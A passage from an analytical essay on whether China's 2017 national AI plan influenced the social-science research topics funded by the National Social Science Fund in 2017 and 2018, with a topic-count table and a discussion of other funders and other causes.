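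But the office also wanted a solid research record and plenty of earlier publications. Nobody could build those up between July and September, so the plan was more likely to change how established specialists presented their work than to bring in newcomers. Whether any of the four winning teams cited the plan is unconfirmed.

Later papers are weaker evidence than bids, because a scholar may cite a national plan as background whether or not it affected the project. A project can also address the plan's questions without mentioning it, as the 2018 project on journalism did.

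### The 2018 topics

The 2018 round is a fairer test of the plan's influence, because the National Planning Office asked for topics on 3 January 2018, more than five months after the plan's release. In its call, *关于征集2018年度国家社科基金重大项目选题的通知* (2018), the office emphasised distinctively Chinese scholarship and traditional culture and did not mention AI. The leading universities under the Ministry of Education could each propose up to eight topics, and most other institutions up to three. Experts then voted on the proposals without seeing the proposers' names. The plan could therefore affect the list only if scholars proposed AI topics and other scholars voted for them.

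The table compares the 2017 titles with those in the 2018 list, *2018年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向*. The subject areas are inferred from each topic's place in the list.

| Titles | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 369 | 364 |
| "Artificial intelligence" (人工智能) | 1 | 2 |
| – in philosophy, including ethics | 1 | 0 |
| – in law | 0 | 0 |
| – in linguistics | 0 | 1 |
| – in journalism and communication | 0 | 1 |
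| "Intelligence" or "intelligent" (智能) | 2 | 5 |
| "Big data" (大数据) | 12 | 12 |
| – in law | 1 | 4 |

An increase from one title to two is too small to credit to the plan. Topic 286, in linguistics, was on building a collection of language from people with mental disorders, and on language research for brain science and AI. Topic 307 was on journalism ethics and regulation in the age of AI. It was the only one of the 364 topics whose title combined AI with ethics or law, although topic 306, on guiding people's values about information in "the intelligent age", came close.

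None of the philosophy titles was about AI. The closest were on the philosophy of information, the logic of Chinese metaphor, and how the symbols in a language-processing program get their meaning. This may be because the office's call ruled out topics that duplicated existing major projects. If a team had won topic 36 in 2017, another broad project on the philosophy of AI would have been hard to propose a few months later.

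Legal scholars gained more new topics, but mostly on data. They included legislation on big data, a system of personal data rights, and the difficulties of combining judicial reform with modern technology. These topics cover the State Council's concerns about privacy and the courts. There was still nothing on liability for AI, its legal status or driverless cars, which the plan addressed most specifically.

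The list could change quickly when the Party's priorities did. The phrase "new era" (新时代), which Xi Jinping made a central slogan at the Party Congress of October 2017, appears in 32 of the 2018 titles and none of the 2017 ones. The National Planning Office listed the congress among the guiding documents in its 2018 tender announcement, *2018年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2018). It had already built the guide for the smaller 2018 grants around the congress, according to *2018年度国家社会科学基金项目申报公告* (2017). Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 tender lists the AI plan among its guiding documents.

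The Ministry of Science and Technology, by contrast, stated at the start of its 2018 call for AI projects (*科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*) that the purpose was to implement the plan. The ministry offered 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks, or about 54 million each. The usual grant for a major project in the social sciences that year was between 600,000 and 800,000 yuan.

Other funders also covered the missing subjects better than the National Social Science Fund. The Ministry of Education included "philosophical reflections on artificial intelligence" in its 2018 list of major projects. A separate state programme for legal research listed the legal regulation of AI in its guide, *2018年度国家法治与法学理论研究项目课题指南目录*. A philosopher or lawyer who wanted to study AI in 2018 therefore had better options elsewhere. These topics don't prove, though, that the national AI plan led the funders to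 include them.

### The journalism project

Topic 307 was awarded as grant 18ZDA308, which Lin and Chen of Jinan University's journalism school acknowledge in their 2020 article on the ethics of information. They do not name the project's leader.

Their article overlaps with the plan without citing it. For instance, they ask whether the designer, the user or the robot should be responsible when a medical robot misdiagnoses a patient, which is close to the State Council's question about liability. But the official Chinese documents they discuss are mostly notices from the COVID-19 epidemic, and their model for privacy is the European Union's data protection law. They also recommend "constructive news", an idea from Europe and the United States that reports should offer possible solutions as well as describe problems.

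The article shows that a project on AI ethics could draw on recent events and foreign law without needing the plan, but one article can't show how the team justified its bid.

### Why did AI research grow?

The best evidence that the plan had a wider effect comes from journal articles. Wuhan University Library found that the number of Chinese papers on AI in the humanities and social sciences grew quickly after July 2017, while international output grew slowly until 2019. If worldwide interest in AI were the only cause, both should have risen at about the same time, so the earlier Chinese rise suggests a local cause, and the plan is a strong candidate.

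However, the library's count starts in 2017, so it can't show whether Chinese output was already rising before the plan. The fund's AI-related projects fit the plan's timing less well, since they increased most sharply in 2020, three years after the plan. Scholars may have needed time to publish enough to win grants, or the growth may have had other causes.

One possible influence is AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google DeepMind. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. The match against Lee took place nine months before the office listed the philosophy of the intelligent revolution, so it fits the origins of topic 36 better than the plan does. But the timing alone doesn't prove that the match prompted the topic.

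Language models are a likely cause of more recent interest, including the articles by Yuan and Duan. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, too late to explain the surge of 2020 or any earlier project.

By 2021 the fund was supporting a major project on the philosophy of responsible AI and its practice (21&ZD063), which Cheng acknowledges in the 2024 article on human nature. Its subject was much closer to the State Council's interest in ethics than anything in the 2017 or 2018 philosophy lists. A more recent major project, 24ZD320, supported Cheng's *On the Mutual Rebirth of Science-Technology and Philosophy in the Age of AI* (2025). The funding note doesn't give the project's title, so its exact subject is unconfirmed. In the article, Cheng argues that AI is undermining the foundations of traditional philosophy and that philosophers need a new approach to keep up with it.
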